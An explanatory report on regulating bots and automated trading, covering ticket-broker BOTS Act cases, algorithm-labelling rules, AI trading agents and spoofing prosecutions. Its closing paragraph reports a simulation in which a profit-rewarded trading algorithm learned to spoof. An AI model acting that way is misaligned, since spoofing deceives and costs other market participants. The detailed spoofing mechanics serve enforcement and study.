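The offence covers people who make or distribute bots, but not those who only run a bot someone else wrote. It also does little about a farm that writes its own bots and never distributes them. Detection is still necessary despite the law, since the Korean publisher NC is still developing new detectors.

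### Ticket brokers and the BOTS Act

The Better Online Ticket Sales (BOTS) Act of 2016 is a US law against software that buys concert tickets before fans can. It prohibits bypassing controls that a ticket seller uses to enforce its posted purchase limits or its rules on the order of sales. It also prohibits reselling tickets obtained this way if the reseller took part in the scheme or should have known about it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, can seek civil penalties if the offender knew, or should have known from the circumstances, that the conduct was illegal.

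The government brought its first cases in January 2021. According to the Department of Justice, the penalties were $16 million, $11.2 million and $4.4 million against three brokers and their operators. The FTC agreed to accept $3.7 million because they could not pay the rest. More than four years then passed before the next case, which the National Consumers League called only the second enforcement of the law in nearly a decade. Activity has increased since:

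| Defendant | Date of FTC action | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Key Investment Group | August 2025 | Judge refused to dismiss the case; pending |
| Live Nation and Ticketmaster | September 2025 | Judge refused to dismiss the case; trial proposed for 2028 |
| Elite Events | July 2026 | Settled for $10.7 million, of which $300,000 is payable |
| REPS & Company | October 2026 | Lawsuit filed |

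The FTC alleges that Key Investment Group, a Maryland broker, bought at least 379,776 tickets from Ticketmaster in just over a year for nearly $57 million, and resold some of them for about $64 million. The judge's opinion gives a much lower count of 107,265 tickets. For one Taylor Swift concert, the broker allegedly used 49 accounts to buy 273 tickets. That averages about 5.6 per account, just under the limit of six, so checking each account separately might have found nothing wrong. The broker also allegedly received Ticketmaster's verification codes through SIM boxes, machines that hold many phone SIM cards.

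Key Investment Group replied that it did not use bots, so the BOTS Act did not apply. In April 2026, the US District Court for the District of Maryland rejected that defence in *Federal Trade Commission v. Key Investment Group LLC*. The law's operative text applies to "any person" who gets round the controls and does not contain the word "bot". Two senators, one of whom had drafted the law, told the court that they had never meant to limit it to bots. Under this reading, the FTC does not have to prove whether the broker used software or people, but it must still prove at a later stage that the broker got round Ticketmaster's controls.

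The broker has also challenged the FTC's action on constitutional grounds. A judge let that challenge continue too, and the FTC asked him in May to reconsider, according to Law360's *Federal Trade Commission v. Key Investment Group LLC et al*.

One of the broker's executives had already signed an agreement with Washington State in 2018 over software used to bypass Ticketmaster's controls. If the FTC's allegations are true, he did much the same thing again despite the agreement.

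The Elite Events case, reported in July (Sicurella, 2026, *Georgia firm faces FTC fine for reselling tickets to Megan Moroney, Metallica*), shows why the wider reading matters. According to the FTC, the Georgia broker employed hundreds of agents, many of them abroad. They allegedly used fictitious names, thousands of virtual card numbers and browsers that could hold many separate sessions, and exceeded purchase limits at more than 2,400 events. A law that covered only automated purchases might have missed much of this. In the newest case, the FTC accuses REPS & Company of buying millions of tickets by getting around purchase limits (*FTC Sues Ticket Broker REPS & Company Over Illegal Ticket-Buying Tactics*, 2026).

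### Venues that tolerate or miss bots

Key Investment Group also argued that Ticketmaster had encouraged its purchases. The Maryland court left that question for later, but held that the law applies no matter how strictly a ticket seller enforces its own rules. The FTC and seven states similarly allege that Ticketmaster executives deliberately avoided stronger measures against bots and gave brokers software to manage their tickets (Houghton, 2026, *Ticketmaster Must Face FTC Ticket Resale Lawsuit Judge Rules*). Ticketmaster can charge fees on both the original sale and the resale, so it has the same conflict of interest as a poker site that collects rake from bots.

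Ticketmaster says it enforces its ticket limits and is not liable for what brokers do. A judge refused to dismiss the case on 28 September 2026, and in November the plaintiffs asked him to strike out ten of the company's twelve defences (Houghton, 2026, *Live Nation Legal Tracker*). They argue that the BOTS Act makes a company responsible if it takes part in reselling tickets that brokers obtained by evading its limits. The FTC has proposed a trial in April 2028, while Live Nation, Ticketmaster's parent company, wants it in October.

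A rival can also sue a venue. Skillz won $719 million from Papaya over Papaya's false claims about bots. Both kinds of lawsuit come after the harm, often years later. A gambling regulator can act sooner by making bot detection a condition of the venue's licence.

Ontario's regulator, AGCO, requires licensed sites where customers play each other to take measures to "deter, prevent and detect" bots. Sites must also tell players that using a bot counts as cheating, keep records that help investigators, be able to suspend accounts, and monitor how well their policies work. To show a breach, the regulator would have to prove that a site lacked adequate measures, not that a particular customer ran a bot. But the standards set no minimum detection rate, so a site could run a scanner, publish a warning and still miss most of its bots. The monitoring requirement would be more effective if sites had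 to test their detectors on bots they ran themselves and report the results.

In *Extended Deadline for Interactive Gaming Account Continuous KYC Requirement* (2026), the Pennsylvania Gaming Control Board tells gambling sites to keep checking whether the player is a real person, whether that person is using the account, and whether the activity looks suspicious. The board issued the underlying "know your customer" (KYC) rules in January 2025. Most of the rules due in February 2026 took effect that month, including multi-factor authentication and limits on payment methods.

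The board postponed the requirement to collect a new photo ID whenever a player's old one expires, moving it to 28 February 2027. It worried that sites would have to suspend many honest customers, and it let the sites propose risk-based alternatives.

These checks make it harder to rent accounts from strangers, as the Siberian bot group did. They work less well against someone who opens an account in their own name, passes the checks and then starts a bot. This is unsurprising, since the board mainly wants to prevent identity theft, money laundering and play by people who are under 21 or have barred themselves from gambling. A site has to combine the identity checks with evidence from play to catch these bots.

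### Operators abroad and unpaid penalties

The Elite Events settlement imposed a $10.7 million penalty, but the defendants have to pay only $300,000 of it. That is about $125 for each of the 2,400 events, compared with about $4,500 under the full penalty. The firm allegedly bought 277 tickets to a Metallica concert for $50 to $270 each and resold them for $100 to $400. At a profit of just $50 per ticket, it would have made $13,850 from that concert.

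The rest of the order may do more to change the defendants' behaviour. It permanently bans the owners from using multiple accounts or internet addresses to get round ticket limits, or paying with a card in anyone else's name. The FTC could prove a breach of those rules from payment records, without identifying the software they used. The full penalty also becomes due if the owners lied about their finances.

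US authorities could take action against Elite Events because its owners were in Georgia, even though many of their buyers were abroad. Bossland operated from Germany and had many customers in the United States. Poker bot rings can be even harder to pursue, because the operator, the account holders and the site may all be in different countries. Ontario's rules do not help customers of an unlicensed site that ignores those rules.

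Proving who ran the software is easiest when the business has to advertise. MDY promoted Glider's ability to avoid detection on its own website, and the FTC says that Elite Events' owners boasted about their circumvention software in a television documentary. Someone running a private poker bot has no need to advertise. A site may be able to show that twelve accounts run the same program, but that does not identify the operator, and the names on the accounts may belong to people who rented them out. A criminal court would need proof against a particular person, whereas a poker site can freeze the twelve balances without knowing who the operator is.

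## Financial markets: automated trading under a label

Financial regulators mostly allow automated trading. A firm may trade by computer if it tests its software and limits its risks, and in many markets it must also label machine-generated orders. By February 2026, ESMA considered professional trading without algorithms "an exception nowadays". *Statement of Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo* (Giancarlo, 2015) had already put automated trading at up to 70% of regulated futures markets in the United States. Giancarlo was then a member of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates those markets.

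Financial markets allow automated trading under a label partly because someone buying a share mainly wants a good price, whereas a poker player pays to compete with people. A machine that offers to buy and sell all day can make trading cheaper for everyone, even if it also beats slower traders to the best prices.

Exchanges also know who is responsible for each order, so they at least have a firm to question, while a poker site may never learn who runs a bot. An exchange's members are mostly licensed firms, and everyone else trades through a member. The European Union's *Directive 2014/65/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), known as MiFID II, keeps the member responsible even when a client sends orders directly through the member's connection.

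The exchange may still not know which program made a trade, or why. *Algo Flagging* (2014), a guide from Eurex, Germany's main derivatives exchange, explained why supervisors wanted to know. One trader used to be directly responsible for a trade, but knowledge of an automated strategy was spread across a firm's staff. Firms were reluctant to explain their strategies even to regulators, and it was hard to prove that anyone had intended to break the rules.

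### Germany's numbered algorithms

Germany's High-Frequency Trading Act took effect in May 2013. According to *Translation of the main provisions of the High Frequency Trading Act* (2014), published by BaFin, the country's financial regulator, exchanges must provide a way for firms to mark algorithmic orders and identify the algorithm used. Firms had to start marking their orders this way in April 2014. The requirement covers slower algorithms as well as high-frequency trading, which is very fast algorithmic trading that typically involves many orders and short holding periods.

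The guidelines that Eurex passed on to its members required a firm to attach an identifier to an order if software set any of seven features without human involvement: the instrument, whether to buy or sell, the size, the order type, the price limit, the trading venue or the moment of sending. The firm had to do so again whenever the software changed or deleted the order.

The identifier covered the whole chain of automated decisions. Suppose a firm has five routines, numbered 1 to 5. Routine 5 creates an order, and routines 3, 4 and 1 adjust it in turn. The firm could label the result 5341. An order that took a different route through the same routines would need a different label.

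A firm also needed a new label if it changed an instruction in a way that altered the algorithm's behaviour. Switching to a different news supplier did not require a new label if the algorithm treated the news the same way. A program that could aim for either the average price over time or the average weighted by trading volume needed two labels.

A label could get lost when an order passed through two firms. If firm B sent an algorithmic order through firm A, and A forwarded it unchanged, A had to pass on B's identifier or a unique translation of it. If A's own software changed the price or timing, A had to send only its own identifier. The exchange would then know that an algorithm had handled the order, but not that another algorithm had decided to trade.

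The law also let supervisors demand a description of a firm's strategies and trading limits at any time, and prohibit a strategy to prevent rule-breaking or disorder. Firms that used high-frequency methods to trade only their own money now needed a licence. An exchange's disciplinary committee could fine a firm up to €250,000 for breaking exchange rules, or exclude it for up to 30 trading days.

Before the marking began, *Algo flagging looms large in Germany* by Parsons reported industry concern about its effect on performance and trading volumes. But trading firms had less reason to lie than a poker bot's operator does, because labelling their orders truthfully took some programming, while a poker operator who admitted to using a bot would lose the account.

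### Two decisions on every European order

MiFID II extended marking across the European Union in January 2018. Exchanges must be able to identify algorithmic orders, the algorithms that created them and the people who initiated them. The rules separate the investment decision (whether to buy or sell) from the execution decision (how to carry out the trade).

Eurex's *MiFID II / MiFIR Flagging Requirements* shows how a firm records these decisions when it trades for a client. Each decision has one field for an identifier and another for a code, which is 22 for an algorithm and 24 for a person:

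| Who decides | Investment decision | Execution decision |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's algorithm makes both decisions | Algorithm's identifier, 22 | Algorithm's identifier, 22 |
| A person at the firm decides to buy, and its algorithm executes | Person's code, 24 | Algorithm's identifier, 22 |
| The client decides to buy, and the firm's algorithm executes | Empty | Algorithm's identifier, 22 |
| The client makes both decisions | Empty | "NORE", 24 |

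"NORE" means that nobody at the firm made the execution decision. A further field identifies the client.

The last row shows that the fields don't record whether a client used software, because they describe decisions made within the firm. If a client's algorithm makes both decisions, the order still carries 24, the code for a person. The exchange can see the client's identity and a separate mark for direct access, but neither shows whether software chose the trade.

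The reports that firms send to regulators after a trade have the same limit. *Identification of person or computer algorithm responsible for the investment decision*, in the handbook of the FCA, the British regulator, requires a firm to name the person or algorithm only if the firm was trading for itself or had authority to choose investments for the client. The algorithm's identifier must be unique to a set of code or a trading strategy, and the firm can't reuse it for another.

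Eurex members must also register their algorithms. Eurex's *Mini Reporting handbook* (2026) requires a contact address for those responsible for testing and certifying each algorithm. Firms cannot delete an algorithm's identifier, and may change its registration only to update the contact. Eurex sends error reports three times during the day and once overnight, listing unregistered identifiers that firms have used. This check catches a missing registration, but not an algorithmic order that a firm has marked as human.

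The label can also help prevent unwanted trades. Since April 2021, Eurex has required firms to add a matching code when the same algorithm makes both decisions on orders for the firm's own account. The code stops those orders from trading with each other during continuous trading.

### A simpler mark in Chicago

The manual-or-automated field at CME Group's American futures exchanges is older than the European labels. CME Group's *Manual/Automated Trading Indicator (FIX Tag 1028)* (2012) dates the requirement to fill in this field to June 2011. The exchanges added it to their rulebooks the following year.

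Firms mark each order as manual or automated. If a trader types in one order and software then generates a related one, the first is manual and the second automated. A team that shares an operator code for an automated system may send only automated orders under that code. Anyone who enters an order by hand has to use a personal code.

The field doesn't identify the algorithm, so an investigator needs other records to link orders to one program. Firms have to keep a log of their messages to and from the exchange, including this field, for at least five years. CME Group also expects clearing firms, which guarantee their customers' trades, to explain the requirement to those customers and check that they fill in the field correctly.

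CME's field has one advantage over the European ones because it applies no matter who owns the computer, so a client's algorithm should be labeled as automated even if the broker made no decisions.

### India and China bring in private investors

India's rules focus more on individuals. SEBI's *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading* (2025), a circular from the country's securities regulator, set up a system for private investors who trade by algorithm through their brokers. The exchange gives each registered algorithm an identifier, which its orders must carry.

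The circular distinguishes "white box" algorithms, whose logic the customer can see and reproduce, from "black box" algorithms, whose logic is hidden. Anyone who sells a black-box algorithm must also register as a research analyst. *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2025), from India's National Stock Exchange (NSE), refers providers to separate approval criteria.

People who write their own algorithms need to register them, through their broker, only if the algorithms exceed the exchanges' threshold of ten orders per second. They may share their algorithms only with close family, according to *SEBI’s New Framework for Safer Retail Algo Trading*, a summary by QuantInsti, a company that teaches algorithmic trading. Slower programs that connect through a broker's programming interface use a generic identifier, so the exchange can tell that software sent the order but not which strategy it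 followed.

SEBI originally planned to start in August 2025. Brokers and software sellers asked for more time, and SEBI moved the date to October. It then phased in the requirements, with the full system applying to all brokers from April 2026.

Since October 2024, China Securities Regulatory Commission rules have required investors who use programs to generate or place orders automatically to report to their broker and wait for the broker to confirm the report before they start automated trading. The report covers the account, the size and source of its funds, the type of strategy, the maximum rate of orders and the software. The broker passes this information on to the exchange.

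High-frequency traders have to report more, including where their servers are and how they have tested their systems. Since July 2025, China's stock exchanges have classed an account as high-frequency if it reaches 300 orders and cancellations in a second, or 20,000 in a day. Spread evenly over a four-hour trading day, 20,000 is about 1.4 per second, so a steady program can reach the daily threshold without ever coming close to the one-second threshold.

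The authorities learn from China's report which accounts use programs, while a label identifies the individual orders that a program placed. If an account holder places one trade by hand and a program places the next hundred, the authorities cannot tell from the report alone which trades were automated.

### Who can see the label

An investor who buys shares on an exchange doesn't normally learn whether a machine sold them. MiFID II requires exchanges to give regulators this information on request, but doesn't require them to give it to the other party in the trade. Even the exchange may not know exactly what a label means. For the German system, Global Trading described a recommended identifier that only the trading firm and its regulator might understand, so that the exchange would not learn the firm's strategy.

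Secrecy protects firms that have a legitimate reason to hide their plans. If a pension fund is selling a million shares through an algorithm, other traders who recognise its label on the first thousand could sell ahead of it and drive down the price. A public mark that identified orders only as automated would reveal much less, but it would also give the trader on the other side very little information when most professional orders involve an algorithm.

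The labels are therefore mainly a tool for supervision. They help an investigator connect orders from one program, in a spoofing case, for example, but leave other investors no better informed. To learn how traders respond to algorithms, experimenters have had to tell the traders about them.

### Two estimates of high-frequency trading

The ESMA report *High-frequency trading activity in EU equity markets* (Bouveret, Guillaumie and colleagues, 2014) shows how much an estimate of machine trading can depend on the method. It examined 100 stocks from nine countries during May 2013, using data on 10.5 million trades and 456 million messages from 12 trading venues. German firms were not yet labelling their orders, so the researchers had to identify high-frequency trading themselves.

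In their first method, the researchers classified whole firms by their main business, using company websites, newspaper articles, industry events and sometimes information from supervisors. They classified 20 of 394 groups of firms as high-frequency traders and counted everything those groups traded as high-frequency trading.

For the second method, the researchers measured how long each group of firms' orders in each stock lasted before the group changed or cancelled them. If the quickest 10% of these changes and cancellations came within 100 milliseconds, they counted all of the group's trading in that stock as high-frequency. A group could therefore count as high-frequency in one stock but not in another.

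The second method gave a much higher share on every measure:

| Measure | Firms on the list | Short-lived orders |
|---|---|---|
| Value traded | 24% | 43% |
| Number of trades | 30% | 49% |
| Number of orders | 58% | 76% |

Investment banks account for most of the difference. None of them was on the list, because high-frequency trading was not their main business, but their fast trading made up 22 of the 43 percentage points in the second estimate of value traded. Firms on the list contributed 19 points, and other firms about 2.

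The first method misses a bank's high-frequency trading desk. The second can overcount, because one fast desk may make all of a bank's trading in a stock count as high-frequency, including slow orders for clients. Bouveret and colleagues therefore treated 24% as a lower bound and 43% as a likely upper bound.

The groups identified by the two methods only partly overlapped. Listed firms accounted for 24% of the value traded, but only 19 percentage points of that passed the speed test, leaving about 5% of all trading that was on the list but not fast enough. Adding this to the 43% that passed the speed test brings the share that met at least one test to about 48%.

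The speed test's results also depended on its limit of 100 milliseconds. The share of value traded that counted as high-frequency trading fell to 37% with a limit of 50 milliseconds and rose to 60% with 500. On the Spanish exchange, the share was 32% under the speed test but zero under the list, because none of the firms on the list was a direct member. In Italy, the list gave the higher share, at 25% compared with 20% under the speed test.

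The methods gave opposite results for whether high-frequency trading rose or fell on Deutsche Börse when Germany's law took effect halfway through the month. The listed firms' share fell from 23% to 19%, while the share that passed the speed test rose from 34% to 36%. A regulator with only one of these measures could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about the law.

Neither method measured algorithmic trading as a whole. An algorithm that buys a few shares every ten minutes is not high-frequency, but it would need a label under the German and EU rules. Labels are better suited to finding these slower programs, because the programs' orders may look much like a person's.

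Detection is still useful for checking labels. If a firm marks an order as a person's decision and cancels it 20 milliseconds later, software almost certainly cancelled it. A regulator could search for such contradictions without guessing the origin of every order. This would expose falsely labelled programs only if they act faster than a person could.

### Regulation AT and the fight over source code

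In December 2015, the CFTC tried to go further than marking orders by proposing Regulation Automated Trading (Regulation AT). The rule would have required certain automated trading firms to register with the CFTC even if they held no customers' money. It also prescribed risk controls for trading firms, the brokers that handle their trades, and exchanges.

The most disputed part would have required firms to preserve the source code of their trading programs and produce it at the CFTC's request without a subpoena. Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo warned in his *Statement of Dissent* (2016) that this requirement would undo any public good the rule achieved.

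A trading firm's code can be its most valuable possession. A rival who obtained it could copy the strategy or predict the firm's trades and profit from them, so a leak from the regulator could do the firm permanent harm. But a regulator investigating a sudden crash may need the code to find out what the program was built to do, because the orders alone show only how it traded.

The CFTC offered a compromise in November 2016. Staff could obtain the code only through a subpoena or a "special call", and the commissioners would have to vote to approve either one, according to the law firm Cadwalader (2016). The new version also limited registration to firms above a certain trading volume, according to the industry body FIA (2016). Giancarlo still voted against it because a special call was not a subpoena, but the commission voted two to one to put the proposal out for comment.

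The proposal never became law, because the CFTC voted three to two in June 2020 to withdraw both versions. In its Federal Register notice (2020), the CFTC rejected the registration requirement, the detailed list of controls and access to source code without a subpoena. The chairman, Heath Tarbert, argued that a list of controls drawn up in 2015 would have kept the rules fixed while technology changed.

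The CFTC proposed three broader principles on the same day. Exchanges would need rules to prevent and reduce disruption from electronic trading, risk controls on all electronic orders, and a process for reporting serious disruptions. One of the dissenters, Rostin Behnam, replied that exchanges already did most of this. He argued that mandatory message limits could have prevented a surge in the autumn of 2019, when message traffic in one major futures market reportedly increased tenfold.

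Regulation AT's failure is weak evidence against labels, because the objections concerned registration, costs and access to code, and CME's marking requirement stayed in force throughout the dispute. Germany's approach suggests a compromise. An identifier shows that two orders came from the same program without revealing how the program works, and a suspicious supervisor can ask for a description of the strategy. That description may be incomplete or misleading, so an investigator might still need the code in a serious case, but this would be a narrower power than access to code on request.

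### AI agents with brokerage accounts

A general-purpose AI model can now trade through an ordinary person's account. In 2025 the American broker Alpaca released software that connects AI assistants to its accounts and lets them place orders. An agent that can operate a web browser may be able to trade at other brokers too. Its owner might ask it to invest $500 in a promising chipmaker and let it choose the company, the price and when to buy.

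Under ESMA's interpretation, this is algorithmic trading because software determines the details of the order. But the EU's fields were designed for decisions made inside investment firms, and the customer's agent is outside the firm, so the investment field would be empty. If the broker used its own algorithm to execute the order, that algorithm would appear in the execution field, but the agent that chose the shares would not appear anywhere.

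ESMA's 2026 briefing partly addresses responsibility for such orders. When one market participant's algorithm starts an order and another firm executes it, ESMA treats the executing firm as engaged in algorithmic trading and responsible for the required controls. ESMA's example involves two firms, and it is unclear whether the same applies to a private customer's AI agent. Even if it does, the broker has no field for recording that the agent made the investment decision.

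CME's rule fits these agents better, because an order that an agent generates should carry the automated mark. But the customer or broker still has to apply the mark correctly, and if the agent clicks the buttons in the broker's ordinary app, the broker may mistake it for the customer. Similarly, India's generic identifier helps only if the order arrives through a channel the broker knows is automated, and an agent that makes ten trades a day will not reach the threshold of ten orders per second. China's reporting rule has no minimum speed, but it depends on customers recognising that asking an AI assistant to trade counts as using a program.

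The EU's AI Act does little to help people find out that they are trading with an AI agent. ESMA notes that the law does not currently class algorithmic trading as high-risk, but that its transparency duties may apply to systems "intended to interact directly with natural persons". A broker's chatbot that takes customers' instructions seems to qualify, so customers would be told that it is a machine. An agent that places orders in an anonymous order book probably does not, because the other trader deals through the exchange and never communicates with the agent.

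AI agents also make it harder to decide what an identifier refers to. The German guidelines defined an algorithm as a fixed, "well-defined" sequence of instructions. A general model may read the news and make a different plan each day without any change to its code. Giving every plan its own identifier would produce thousands of labels that nobody could use, while a single identifier for the model would group unrelated strategies together. An identifier for the agent's operator and model version, backed by a saved record of the agent's instructions and actions, would probably be more useful to an investigator.

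The issue is more pressing in prediction markets, which sell contracts that pay a fixed amount, usually $1, if a stated event happens. Before fees, one side's profit on a contract is the other side's loss, so a casual customer trading against a better-informed machine is in much the same position as a poker player facing a bot. Polymarket, a large prediction market, has published code for building AI agents that trade on it. Its trades are visible on a public blockchain, which shows a wallet's address but not whether a person or a program controls it.

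Estimates of the bot share in such a market have to rely on behaviour, and they can vary even when researchers agree about which accounts are bots. Suppose a market has 950 people who each place two $50 orders a day, and 50 bots that each place two hundred $5 orders. Bots then make up 5% of accounts, 84% of orders and 34% of the money in those orders. The claim that "most trading is by bots" would be true of orders but false of accounts or money.

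In the United States, the CFTC also regulates prediction markets such as Kalshi. None of the three principles it proposed in 2020 requires an exchange to mark machine orders, so the choice is largely up to each exchange. Orders for event contracts on CME's main electronic system must be marked as manual or automated, but a customer on the other side of the trade does not see the mark.

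## Policing what trading algorithms do

An exchange can learn from a label that software placed an order, but not whether the order was honest. Regulators therefore also look for forbidden conduct, and most of the rules are the same for people and algorithms. This means that investigators, unlike poker sites, don't need to prove that a machine was acting. But in the United States they often have to prove what somebody intended, which can be just as hard.

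### How spoofing works

A spoofer places orders intending to cancel them, usually to mislead others about supply or demand. Traders and their programs watch the order book for clues about where the price is going. If large sell orders suddenly appear, many will expect the price to fall and offer to sell for less. The spoofer can then buy from them cheaply and cancel the large orders.

Congress outlawed spoofing on US futures exchanges in 2010, defining it as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". In 2015 Michael Coscia, a futures trader, became the first person convicted under this law. Judge Ripple (2017), in *United States v. Michael Coscia*, described one cycle of his trading in copper:

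| Step | Small order | Large orders on the other side |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offer to sell 5 contracts at $3.2755 a pound | Offers to buy at $3.2740, then $3.2745, then $3.2750 |
| 2 | Sells 5 contracts at $3.2755 | Cancel |
| 3 | Offer to buy 5 contracts at $3.2750 | Offers to sell 184 contracts at $3.2770, then $3.2765 |
| 4 | Buys 5 contracts at $3.2750 | Cancel |

The cycle took about two-thirds of a second. A copper contract covers 25,000 pounds, so a gain of 0.05 cents a pound on five contracts came to $62.50. Coscia's software repeated such cycles tens of thousands of times over ten weeks in 2011 and made him $1.4 million.

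### The case against Coscia

A spoofer's main risk is that somebody accepts one of the large orders, which exposed Coscia to as much as $50 million at a time. He hired a programmer, Jeremiah Park, to write software that avoided this. It cancelled the large orders after a set time, usually measured in milliseconds, or as soon as anyone filled part of one or the small order had traded in full. Park testified that Coscia wanted the program to act "like a decoy" and draw a reaction from other algorithms.

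The exchanges' records matched that design:

| Exchange | Share of small orders that traded | Share of large orders that traded |
|---|---|---|
| CME | 35.61% | 0.08% |
| Intercontinental Exchange | About 52% | 0.5% |

On CME, Coscia's small orders were about 445 times as likely to trade as his large ones. A compliance director at the Intercontinental Exchange testified that a trader's orders are normally all roughly the same size, with a single cancellation rate. Only 0.57% of Coscia's large orders stayed on the market for more than a second, compared with 65% of large orders from other high-frequency traders.

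Coscia replied that his orders were real, since anyone quick enough could trade with them, and thousands of trades resulted. He also argued that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders, so the law gave prosecutors no clear way to distinguish him from them. The court answered that an honest trader may cancel an order because something changes after he places it, while a spoofer intends to cancel when he places it. It upheld his conviction and three-year sentence.

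Ripple noted that no single piece of this evidence necessarily establishes spoofing. The software's design seems the most damaging piece. A nervous trader might cancel many large orders, but would have little reason to cancel them just because a small order on the other side had traded. When investigators asked Coscia why only the large orders had these safeguards, he said, "That's just how it was programmed."

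### Sarao and the flash crash

Navinder Sarao spoofed from his home in London for about five years, even though exchanges had questioned him near the start. He traded E-minis, CME futures that track the S&P 500 index of American shares. In June 2009 he asked for changes to his trading software, including a "cancel if close" function. The resulting program placed four to six large sell orders slightly above the best offer and moved them whenever the price moved, to keep them visible but unfilled.

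The CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Civil Monetary Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2015) compared these orders with other traders' on twelve days:

| | Sarao's program | Other traders |
|---|---|---|
| Average order size | 504 contracts | 7 contracts |
| Average changes per order | 161 | Fewer than 1 |
| Orders cancelled without a trade | Over 99% | Under 49%, for orders of similar size |

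The last row is also evidence against part of Coscia's argument. A cancellation rate of 99% is close to the 98% he cited for high-frequency traders, but it is unusually high for orders of the same size.

CME first contacted Sarao in March 2009, about orders that he entered and cancelled before the market opened. A year later it warned his broker that he had received 1,613 "This order is not in the book" rejections in five minutes. The FBI agent LaBerta (2015) wrote in *Criminal Complaint* that the broker's staff could see that he was using an automated program and deleting a huge number of orders. Sarao apologised and said he had been showing a friend what "high frequency geeks" did all day. When Eurex asked in July 2010 whether he deleted his orders automatically, he replied that he did everything by hand. Another broker's records, which identified the program behind each order, later contradicted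 this kind of denial. They showed that the automated program had sent more than 99% of the layered sell orders.

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. Sarao's program had kept sell orders for 3,000 to 3,600 contracts in the E-mini order book for more than two hours that day. They made up 20% to 29% of all the sell orders, and by the end they nearly equalled all the buy orders combined. He cancelled them at 1:40 p.m. Chicago time, about a minute before the steepest fall began, but kept placing other spoof orders by hand until 1:45.

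Sarao was probably one cause among several. If his 3,600 contracts were 29% of the sell side when he cancelled them, other sellers were offering about 8,800, more than twice what buyers wanted. Some of those sellers may have been reacting to him, but the market would probably have been lopsided anyway. The CFTC announced in *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) that he had admitted contributing to the imbalance and would have to pay about $38.6 million.

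The CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share trading, had investigated the crash for five months without finding Sarao. Andrei Kirilenko, one of the investigators, later said their study of futures had relied mainly on completed trades, according to a Bloomberg report in Gulf Times. Orders that Sarao placed and cancelled would not have appeared. The case began with a whistle-blower who had spent hundreds of hours analysing data, according to the law firm Hagens Berman. Outside researchers had also connected the crash with an imbalance of orders, but they could not see the codes identifying who placed each order, according to the HuffPost opinion article *Lessons From the "Flash Crash" Regulatory Fiasco*. CME had those codes and had already warned Sarao, so a lack of data was only part of the failure in his case.

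### JPMorgan's traders

JPMorgan agreed in 2020 to pay more than $920 million over spoofing by 15 traders, according to Schoenberg and Robinson's *JP Morgan will pay record settlement to resolve ‘spoofing’ case* (2020). The spoofing took place in precious metals and US government debt from at least 2008 to 2016. The CFTC's *Order Instituting Proceedings Pursuant to Section 6(c) and (d)* (2020) put the bank's gain at $172 million and other traders' losses at $312 million.

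In September 2011, for example, a trader who wanted to buy 50 Treasury futures contracts placed an order to sell 3,000. The purchase began to go through 36 milliseconds later, and the trader cancelled the sell order in less than a third of a second. Investigators also had the traders' chat messages, including an exchange in which a trader described a colleague's large bids to a salesman, who soon replied, "that worked!"

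The bank could not effectively detect spoofing before 2014. It then installed a better system but still failed to stop the traders, despite alerts from the system, questions from CME and the CFTC, and an allegation from one of the bank's own traders. According to JD Supra, the CFTC said that new data technology had helped it bring its three largest spoofing cases, including this one.

### What surveillance systems look for

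A common first check is the order-to-trade ratio, which has more than one definition. At Coscia's trial, an expert divided the average size of his orders by the average size of his trades and got 1,592%, compared with 91% to 264% for other traders. European exchanges instead count orders and trades:

ratio = (orders / trades) − 1

A firm that places 1,000 orders and makes 20 trades has a ratio of 49. An honest firm that constantly updates its prices can easily reach that, so the ratio is useful for choosing whom to examine but is weak evidence of wrongdoing.

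Cancellation times are more revealing when an investigator compares them with trades on the other side of the book. Suppose a trader cancels 1,000 large buy orders in a day, and any half-second has a 2% chance of containing one of the trader's own small sales. About 20 of the cancellations should come within half a second after a sale by chance. If 600 do, the sales are almost certainly triggering the cancellations. A firm that quotes prices on both sides may produce the same pattern innocently, by updating all its quotes after each trade, but its buy and sell orders will usually be of similar size, unlike Coscia's.

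An investigator can also measure how lopsided the order book becomes while a trader's orders are in it. On sample days in April and May 2010, the imbalance in the E-mini book averaged about 500 contracts when Sarao's program was off, but sell orders exceeded buy orders by 3,000 when it was on. Prices typically fell while the program ran and recovered after it stopped. Sarao switched it on and off many times a day, so investigators could repeat the comparison, which makes coincidence an unlikely explanation.

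Spoofing is harder to recognise when the trader places the deceptive orders on one platform and makes the real trade on another. A trader could place large sell orders in Treasury futures, buy Treasury bonds on another platform where prices follow the futures, and then cancel the sell orders. The futures exchange would see only cancelled orders, and the bond platform would see only an ordinary purchase. To detect the spoofing, someone has to combine the two sets of records, which requires a common identifier for the trader and closely matched clocks.

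### Audit trails

After the flash crash, the SEC ordered the construction of the Consolidated Audit Trail, a single database for American shares and options. Exchanges and brokers must report when they receive, route, change, cancel or execute an order, with the time and a code for the customer. Five years after the crash, Fortune (2015) found that nobody had built it. Brokers began reporting in 2020.

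The database has since met resistance over privacy and cost. In February 2025 the SEC stopped requiring names, addresses and birth years for most individual investors, though regulators can still use the database to track each of them by a code. In July 2025 a federal appeals court struck down its funding plan, partly because exchanges could have passed their whole share of the cost to brokers. The SEC then began a wider review of what the database should collect and who should pay for it.

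Even a complete version would not have contained the orders of Coscia, Sarao or JPMorgan's futures traders, because it doesn't cover futures. For futures, regulators depend on the exchanges' logs and on brokers to monitor their customers. The CFTC (2024) fined JPMorgan $200 million because billions of its clients' order messages on one exchange never reached its surveillance systems between 2014 and 2021. Most of these messages came from three algorithmic trading firms. The bank had not checked the data for gaps because it assumed that a feed direct from an exchange must be complete.

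### Algorithms that learn to manipulate or collude

Coscia and Sarao both told programmers what they wanted, which gave prosecutors evidence of intent. A learning algorithm might discover spoofing without such instructions. In a 2022 simulation, the computer scientist David Byrd rewarded a trading program only for profit, and it learned to spoof. When he added a penalty for activity that resembled spoofing, the program stopped spoofing and still made money, though less than before.

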